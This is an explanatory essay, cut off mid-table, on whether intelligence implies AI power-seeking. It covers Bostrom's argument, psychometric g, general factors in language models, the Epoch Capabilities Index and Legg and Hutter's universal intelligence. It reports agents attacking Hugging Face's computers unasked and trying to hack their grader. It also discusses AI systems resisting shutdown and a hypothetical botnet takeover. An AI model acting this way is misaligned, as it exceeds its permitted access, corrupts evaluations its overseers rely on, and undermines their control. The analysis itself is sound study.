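# Does Intelligence Imply Power-Seeking, and Can "Intelligence" Support Claims That AI Will Surpass Humans?

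## What exactly is claimed about intelligence, superiority and power?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means behaviour by which a system gains or keeps the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Examples include acquiring money or computers and stopping people from switching it off. Some researchers expect such behaviour from almost any AI system that becomes much more intelligent than humans. Others think this expectation rests on a confused idea of intelligence, or on a tendency to attribute human ambitions to machines.

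The idea of a machine that outthinks people goes back at least to the 1960s. The argument that such a machine would seek power took much of its current form from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom built on two papers Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. In the summer of 2026, AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of another firm, Hugging Face. By September, newspapers and politicians were arguing about the end of humanity.

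People seldom write the argument out in full. The usual version has five steps:

1. Intelligence is a quantity, and an AI system can have more of it than humans have.
2. More intelligence brings more ability to achieve ends.
3. A highly intelligent system will have goals.
4. Almost any goal makes power useful.
5. So a highly intelligent system will seek power over humans.

The conclusion needs all of it. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 33 per cent for the whole chain. (Critics have long picked the case apart this way. A talk from 2016, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, broke Bostrom's book on the subject into premises, starting with the plain observation that thinking minds exist.)

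The move from step 4 to step 5 is also bigger than it looks. Money is useful for almost any purpose, yet most people do not rob banks, because the risk deters them or they care about other things too. The words "over humans" also appear only in the conclusion. A system could want electricity and computing time without wanting to rule anybody, although it might end up seeking power over people if they stood in the way.

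The systems at issue in 2026 are mostly language models. Developers train these programs on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the programs write by making such predictions repeatedly. A language model becomes an AI agent when it can use software tools and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, a person or an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

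Theorists often work with something tidier. They give an imaginary agent a utility function, a rule that attaches a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An expected-utility maximiser then picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where U(*o*) is the number for outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A score in reinforcement learning is something different. It shapes the system during training, and it does not follow that the finished system values the score, or anything else, in the way the formula describes. A good deal of the argument about step 3 turns on that gap.

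### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later definitions echo his. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

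The argument depends on the word "all" in the definition. A machine that beat everyone at everything except designing machines would not meet the definition, and no explosion would follow from it. The definition does not include goals or power. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he left open whether it would be.

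Bostrom's standard definition of superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted by Rafizadeh in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*. This is looser than Good's definition, because "virtually all" permits exceptions and somebody has to decide which domains are of interest. Good compares his machine with the cleverest individual and Bostrom compares his with humans in general, but neither mentions people working together in companies, laboratories and armies. This omission matters for step 5, because a system that sought power over humans would face organisations.

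Both definitions specify how much intelligence a machine must have, but not what intelligence is. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given result, whatever that result is. This instrumental notion of intelligence is deliberately minimal.

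To show how thin this sense of intelligence is, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be a superb planner, and so highly intelligent in this sense. Bostrom uses this sense because, for predicting what a system will do, skill at reaching goals matters more than whether a philosopher would approve of the goals.

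In ordinary usage, "intelligence" means more than means-ends reasoning. The blog post *bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that people expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence, and that this expectation loses its basis under the narrower definition. Much disagreement about AI starts when people use the word in these two different senses. For example, one person says that a truly intelligent being would see that cruelty is wrong, and another replies that a chess program has no such insight.

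The thin definition makes step 2 close to true by definition, since skill at finding effective means is a large part of the ability to achieve ends, given the opportunity to act. But it makes step 1 harder to establish, because an AI system would have to have more means-ends skill in general, which is harder to test than skill at mathematics or programming.

### Four things people call intelligence

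Suppose a restaurant hires four people. Anna scored highest on the aptitude test the owner gives every applicant. Boris did badly on the test, but on his shifts the food goes out on time and the regulars come back. Carla learned to work the grill in two days, which takes most cooks a month. Dimitri is about average at everything he does, but he can cook, keep the books, fix the dishwasher and talk suppliers out of price rises.

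Anna, Boris, Carla and Dimitri could each be called the most intelligent of the four, depending on how intelligence is defined. It is Anna if intelligence is a score on tests, Boris if it is success at achieving goals, Carla if it is the speed of learning new skills, and Dimitri if it is breadth, the number of different kinds of task a person can handle.

The evidence for step 1 usually comes from something like Anna's test, while step 2 is about Boris. Good's explosion requires machines that are very good at designing machines, and the definitions of superintelligence also require Dimitri's range, at a level far above his. So an argument that starts with test results and ends with a machine that outmanoeuvres humanity has changed its subject, unless somebody shows that the four occur together in AI systems.

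A recent exchange shows how easily people can confuse these senses. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, while working with the company's Claude model. Nobody had verified it when, on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes his post as an implicit reaction to the claim. A correct proof would be a spectacular success at one goal, with a human expert involved, but much weaker evidence of broad ability.

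Wang also warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That number makes sense for learning speed, since a machine could learn a skill in a thousandth of the time a person needs. It mostly does not make sense for the other three, because nobody can reach a goal more than 100 per cent of the time, and a test score twice as high does not show twice as much of whatever the test measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes the more modest claim that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". That claim can be judged separately for each domain, without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity.

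The United States government has meanwhile made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term means the same as the old one in federal law, according to the law firm memo Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. It therefore includes spam filters and is unrelated to Bostrom's sense of "superintelligence". The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. The Week's *'Artificial' or 'super'?* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who called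 the new label "just marketing".

### Capability, propensity and power

Capability, propensity and power also need to be distinguished. Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. Power is its ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, which depends heavily on what its position lets it do.

A locksmith who can open almost any door in town has a capability. Her tendency to open doors only when the owner asks her to is a propensity. How much power she has also depends on other things, such as whether she holds the master keys to the bank, how much money she has, who works for her, and whether the police keep an eye on her. On a desert island she would lose nearly all of her power, even though she would be just as skilled.

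Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are about capability, steps 3 and 5 about propensity, and step 4 about the usefulness of power. A test showing that a model can break into a computer doesn't show whether it would do so unasked. Conversely, a model with a harmful propensity is a small problem as long as it has no access to anything.

"Seeking" power does not have to mean craving it. Omohundro had written of AI "drives", and Bostrom thinks the word misleads, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might or might not hold down. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return. People do it because not doing it brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. The claim about AI systems has the same form, so it is no answer to say that machines have no lust for power. (Whether the claim is true is a different matter.)

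### The quarrel of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticised the press for accepting such claims without checking them just because the people making them also build the technology.

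The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them.

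His worry is about both capability and propensity. He concedes that the damage was small, but says a swarm with greater capabilities and "a similar level of *misalignment*" could have caused a catastrophe. (Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intend.) He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his own judgement, and the essay gives no calculation to support it.

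Amodei starts from something that agents did and asks what would happen if stronger agents did it too, which is a different argument from the five-step one. He has shown little enthusiasm for the more sweeping version. In January 2026, he complained that warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024 had often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He has also described the picture of an AI that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal as a "hidden assumption" of the pessimists. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology*, his January essay, replied that it is "a carefully argued conclusion".

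Some people who are more worried than Amodei have criticized his remedy. In November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, posted on 2 December, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85 km/h.

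Michael I. Jordan, a professor emeritus at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview that the French newspaper Libération published on 4 October. In 2019 he had warned that even the term "artificial intelligence" would cause hysteria. He is most critical of an argument he attributes to the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that researchers have understood how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, that they could then make as many copies as they liked and pool what the copies learn, and that the resulting runaway growth would lead to superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

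He also calls the companies' appeals for regulation "theater", staged by firms that want cover before they sell shares to the public. He may be right, which would be a reason to trust the speakers less, but it would not change the five steps of the argument. The objection to the term "superintelligence" is stronger because it challenges step 1. If the term names nothing that anyone knows how to build or measure, the argument has no subject. Newport (2026) similarly argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to make such a machine or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough.

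Other critics dispute a later step in the argument. Yann LeCun, another machine-learning pioneer, denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and Rafizadeh suspects that people project the status-seeking of an evolved species onto systems with a different history. Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, accepts the danger, putting the risk of doom at 10 per cent, but disputes some of the reasoning. In the debate *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, he and his host, Shapira, disagreed about whether intelligence makes an AI more thoughtful and whether a superintelligence would want to seize the stars.

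Amodei and Jordan agree more about the Hugging Face episode than they seem to. When Cerf asked whether it was fear marketing or a sign of something new in the models, Jordan answered that it was both, and above all bad engineering, because OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. Amodei also holds that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Neither says the agents attacked simply because they were intelligent, which is the kind of explanation that would follow from the five steps. On Jordan's account, ordinary engineering discipline should make such episodes rare, whereas Amodei expects them to become more destructive as capabilities grow, unless work on alignment and safeguards has time to keep up.

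## Is there one general ability, in people or in AI systems?

Step 1 of the argument treats intelligence as a quantity that an AI system can have more of than a person. Psychologists have looked for such a quantity in people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. This pattern is called the positive manifold. Hardly any psychologists dispute that it exists, but they disagree about what causes it.

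A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when they match perfectly, 0 when there is no such connection, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 for a wide range of human tests. The same pattern appears in orangutans, dogs and deer.

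### How to get a factor out of three tests

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, puzzles and memory. Vocabulary correlates with puzzles at 0.56 and with memory at 0.48, and puzzles correlate with memory at 0.42. Spearman's idea was that a single hidden variable, *g*, might lie behind all three. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Calling the loadings *v*, *p* and *m* gives

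*v* × *p* = 0.56, *v* × *m* = 0.48, *p* × *m* = 0.42.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *v*² = 0.64, so the loading of vocabulary is 0.8. The loadings of puzzles and memory are then 0.7 and 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance (the spread in people's scores) that is associated with *g*. The shares for the three tests are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average. In real human samples the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent, so the invented data are at the top of the usual range.

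The neat solution proves very little, because almost any three positive correlations will produce one. With four tests, there are six correlations and only four loadings to account for them, so the one-factor model can fail. Psychologists have had to add narrower factors below *g* for groups of similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones.

Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. For the same three tests it gives 66 per cent rather than 50, because it also includes some of the variance that belongs to each test alone. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not comparable, although people often compare them.

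### Why the factor need not be a thing in the head

The calculation works whether or not anything in the brain corresponds to *g*. If somebody runs a factor analysis on readings from cheap thermometers in various places, the factor will be temperature, which is real and causes the readings. An economic index summarises many numbers but doesn't cause any of them. Both comparisons come from *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017). Psychologists call a factor that causes the scores reflective, and one that only summarises them formative.

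A factor also describes differences between people, not how anyone thinks. If everybody had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and no *g*, yet nobody would be any less intelligent. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example that we learn almost nothing about how people play chess from knowing that some players win because they have trained more.

The choice between the two readings can change the result of a study. One group of researchers had concluded that the ability to work out what other people think and feel comes down to "not much more than *g*", with *g* taken from an American college entrance exam. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, went back to an extended version of the data, with 278 students, and treated *g* as an index. The link then seemed to depend on the language parts of the exam,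 rather than on a general ability alone. (Conway helped to develop one of the formative theories, so he has a stake in this.)

### Four explanations

The obvious explanation is a common cause. Spearman imagined a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have proposed the brain's processing speed or working memory capacity. The best evidence for a common cause is probably that *g* factors from independently assembled test batteries correlate above 0.95 (cited in Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). But no one has found the cause. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (Troche, von Gugelberg and colleagues, 2021) points out that no single process correlates perfectly with *g* or fully accounts for the positive manifold.

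In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor (*g*) can appear without any general ability. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50, two tests will share about 25 and correlate at about 0.5, close to the figure for human tests. On this view, tests correlate because nobody can write a test that uses only one ability. Critics have objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific skill while leaving the others intact. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence from narrow tests is solid, and they think some sampling of abilities is inevitable.

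Process overlap theory, from Kristof Kovacs and Conway, is a more specific descendant of Thomson's idea. It puts most of the overlap in executive attention, meaning the processes that keep a goal in mind and shut out distractions. No single process has to be involved in every test. Suppose test A needs processes 1 and 2, test B needs 2 and 3, and test C needs 3 and 1, where the processes are unrelated and count equally. Each pair of tests then correlates at 0.5, and a factor analysis finds one factor with loadings of about 0.71, although no process is common to all three. (In the full theory the processes don't simply add up like this.)

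Troche and colleagues tested the theory on data from 228 young adults, who had taken 18 short intelligence tests and three reaction-time tasks. One task was to watch for an italic X among other letters, and another was to respond to an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. If the theory is right, different kinds of attention should account for different parts of the positive manifold, but they all accounted for the same part. This is only mild evidence against the theory, because some other set of processes might still behave as predicted.

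Mutualism does without any shared ingredient. It says that abilities help each other to grow, for instance because a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to pick up words. Van der Maas and colleagues borrow the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other. If *x*ᵢ is a person's level of ability *i*, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ.

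The first term is growth at a rate *a*ᵢ towards a limit *K*ᵢ, which depends on genes and environment. The second is the help from the other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

In a simple example, two people have two abilities each, and each ability raises the other with a strength of 0.3. Ella's limits are 10 and 6, and she ends up at about 13.0 and 9.9. Finn's limits are 20 and 6, and he ends up at about 24.0 and 13.2. Finn is better at the second ability too, although his limit for it is the same as Ella's. Across a population, the two abilities will correlate even if their limits are unrelated.

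A simple mutualism model and a simple one-factor model predict exactly the same correlations between tests, so testing many people once cannot show which is right. Researchers have to follow people over time. One objection to mutualism is that the general factor seems to be about equally strong from early childhood on, although it should grow stronger with age if abilities need years to strengthen each other. Van der Maas and a colleague have disputed the premise.

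### Following 785 people

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) compared the theories directly. The researchers tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later on average. Participants defined words in one test and chose the picture that completed a pattern in another.

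The researchers fitted three models to the changes. In the *g* model, one underlying ability drives both scores and neither skill affects the other. In investment theory, an older proposal, people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning improves vocabulary but not the reverse. In mutualism, each skill improves the other. The data looked like mutualism, since people who started out better at either skill gained more in the other.

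By a standard measure, the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely than either rival to be the best of the three. The result is less decisive than that figure suggests. The effects were small, with starting vocabulary accounting for about 4 per cent of the differences in reasoning gains, and starting reasoning for about 2 per cent of the differences in vocabulary gains. Two tests are also a very narrow basis for measuring *g*, and two rounds of testing show only one step of growth. Kievit and colleagues add that schools may place articulate pupils in harder classes, which would link the skills without one directly helping the other. They suspect that *g* and mutualism work together, with development amplifying small early differences, which seems reasonable. The study does make it hard to defend the view that one fixed ability fully explains the link between skills.

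### A ranking with no zero

*g* still ranks people consistently, and the ranking has some value for predicting things like exam results and income. But it only ranks people against each other. An IQ of 100 is the average by definition, and 115 is one standard deviation above it. The scale has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call one person twice as intelligent as another. Going from 115 to 130 is also not necessarily the same gain as going from 85 to 100. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point and argues that measures of AI capability have the same problem.

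Correlations also don't depend on the overall level of performance. If everyone's raw scores doubled, the correlations would stay the same, and so would the factor. Dogs that do well on one test for dogs tend to do well on others, but this doesn't give any dog an IQ on the human scale, because the dog factor comes from differences among dogs. A scale for every kind of agent would need a different basis, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed universal intelligence as one.

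In everyday use, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means a machine at about the human level. Gignac has proposed using the term for the positive manifold instead, and a group of weak AI systems could have AGI in that sense. Finding a general factor among language models would likewise show that some models are better than others across different tasks, but not how good any of them is.

### One factor in 591 language models

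Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in AI models. They cut a list of 3,862 models from Hugging Face's public repository to 591, mainly to remove near-copies. Each model had scores on 12 tests, covering common sense, mathematics, reading, law, medicine and other subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in human samples.

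Part of the gap arises because some of these tests have thousands of questions and a model never gets tired or distracted, so the scores contain less noise than human ones. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still higher than in people. They had also expected four narrower factors below the general one, but that statistical model didn't work. They found the structure they report, with a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading, by exploring the data afterwards.

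They called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence, partly because none of the tests was spatial, and general intelligence should show up in spatial problems as well as verbal ones. They also suspect that the models' scores may reflect achievement, as when a student does well in an exam after studying the material. After IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that its makers had designed it for that game. He thought a new set of IQ tests written by intelligence researchers would be a better test. The restaurant owner in the earlier example has the same problem with Anna, whose high score might mean only that she had practised on old copies of the test.

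### What falls in "The Rise and Fall of G"

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asked whether the general factor among AI models changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. His five main benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) cover general knowledge, school-level arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science, and 19 of the models had results on all five. The first principal component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

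Krakauer compares this with the 40 to 60 per cent typical for people, which exaggerates the difference. A principal component analysis of five human tests that correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 would give about 56 to 60 per cent. The models' scores still correlate with one another far more strongly than people's do.

The title promises a fall, and the figures behind it are these:

| Models in the analysis | Number of models | Benchmarks | Share of first component |
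|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Released from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The scores became less closely correlated even as the average rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two groups of seven models. Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the laboratories followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so models differed mainly in how far each laboratory had taken it. Later, some laboratories built models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some specialised in code or the use of tools. He thinks the field is moving away from a single general ability and towards many abilities.

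This may well be true, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. The 64 per cent comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few for any statistical test. He attributes the drop from 92 to 77 per cent to real divergence because, he argues, models released within a few months of each other share almost no time trend. But the first group covers about a year and the second only six months, so general progress had longer to push up the first figure. Scores near the top of a benchmark also leave models less room to differ. When he scrambled the data to destroy any real connection, the first component still accounted for at least 58 per cent of the variance in one scramble out of 20, because there were only seven models. When he added models one at a time, using four benchmarks, the first component's share never dropped below 90 per cent. He could not confirm a second factor in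 any of his tests.

Krakauer also subtracts the general component and correlates what is left of the scores. Seven of the ten correlations become negative, and the average is −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models get better at one kind of task partly at the expense of another, but the negative correlations are mostly an artefact of the method. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so once it is subtracted, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. This forces the correlations to average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. His finding that competition mathematics clusters with doctoral-level science, and schoolroom arithmetic with programming, is more believable. The same pairs stand out when he removes only the time trend, and in that analysis every correlation is positive.

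### Other reasons for scores to rise together

If children between 4 and 14 take a vocabulary test and a jumping test, their scores will correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Release dates have the same effect on language models' scores, because newer models tend to do better across tests. Krakauer's correction for release date lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent, so time accounts for only part of the general factor.

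Model size is another candidate. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's parameter count (the number of values adjusted during training) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters, with slower gains above that. If bigger models are better at everything, the factor partly measures how large a model each developer could afford. Size would then be a kind of common cause, but one that explains differences between models and needn't correspond to any single mechanism inside them.

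Nearly all language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that has absorbed more of it will know more law and more medicine, whether or not law and medicine draw on any common skill. Many of the models on Hugging Face are modified versions of one another. Ilić and Gignac's last filter removed models of equal size with similar names, but it would miss two versions of the same model with different names. Developers further distort the scores by tuning their models to do well on the best-known benchmarks, more thoroughly than anyone prepares children for tests.

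The choice of tests may matter most. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests come from the same collection of exam questions, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlate at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are practically one test counted three times. A different selection can make abilities look much less related. In Krakauer's data, a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge correlate at only 0.04.

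### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has based the best-known single score for AI models on these correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation is 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one dominant dimension in the data, plus a leftover pattern nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI also acknowledges in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that sparse data spread over many years push the correlations up, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

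The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. Few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would reward models for taking easy tests. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model *m* should get on a benchmark *b*:

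expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores climb around that point. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, from nothing but the table of results, so a benchmark counts as hard if otherwise strong models do badly on it.

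The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, it should score 59 and 72 per cent. A ten-point increase in ECI can therefore mean a much larger improvement on one benchmark than on another.

The index's scale is a convention, which Epoch set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, gave it 167. The formula implies that Astra should score about 85 per cent on WeirdML and 99 per cent on ARC-AGI. Because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, Astra's higher value doesn't mean that it is 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5. The index also has no maximum. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite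 being excellent in its field.

The ECI seems to be a sensible tool for comparing language models, and better than any single benchmark. But Step 1 requires a comparison with humans, and the single scale doesn't work for that.

### Uneven profiles

Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions. Many AI models have the opposite profile. People in the field call such profiles "jagged" because the same system can be far above most humans at one task and below them at another that looks easier. A single index cannot match the rankings on both tests, because it would have to place the same humans both above and below the models.

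The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to address this in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). It added nine groups of human test-takers to the data, from average people to committees of experts, and fitted four abilities instead of the ECI's one, which it named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question-answering. The best models ranked above every human group on the science axis, but below every group except average people on the fluid intelligence axis. The lab finished this work in late August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the exact positions may be out of date.

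Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one did, but the four named here are far from certain. The table of test-takers and benchmarks was only 6 per cent full, with about six scores for each test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The lab also points out that the science axis seems to reward wide recall more than research ability.

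Language models can have jagged profiles and still show a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on science questions and 50, 40 and 30 on puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly, so a single number is enough to rank the models on both. But a person who scores 40 on science and 95 on puzzles doesn't fit into that ranking, because they are below every model on science and above every model on puzzles. A fourth model that scored 100 and 60 would have more of the models' general factor than the other three, and the person would still beat it easily at puzzles.

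## Can intelligence be defined for every kind of agent?

IQ and the Epoch Capabilities Index cannot rank people, dogs, chess programs and language models on a single scale. Legg and Hutter started from the fact that all of these act, and that their actions work out well or badly.

They had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to one idea, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula:

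Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, described only by what it does after any given sequence of events, so it could be a brain, a computer or an enormous table of ready-made answers. An environment, *μ*, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, provided that a computer program can describe it. Chess and slot machines are examples. The sum runs over all such environments, of which there are infinitely many.

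*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, up to a maximum of 1. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as a trainer uses food to show a dog what to do.

*K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, but a trillion random digits have no such program. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8.

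Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because infinitely many equal ones would not add up to a finite total. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58, which would count as wrong on an IQ test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The IQ example is weak support for that appeal, since it mainly shows that people who write IQ tests like simple patterns.

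The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low value. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it can't do anything except play chess. A crude program that only remembers which actions brought reward in which situations ranks higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had invented earlier and that no real computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment at once, gives simpler ones more credence, learns from what it observes and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

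Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score on their measure. Because much of the human brain is set up to process information from the human senses, they wondered whether people would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the exact score of any agent, including a person, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test anyway.

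### A different computer, a different winner

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A card game takes fewer bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for shuffling cards. Legg and Hutter therefore had to choose a single reference machine, an idealised computer on which all the programs run.

Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and only three environments: a maze, a card game and a market. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities 1, 2 and 3, respectively. On another, the card game is simpler to describe than the maze, so those two complexities are swapped.

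| Environment | A's score | B's score | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
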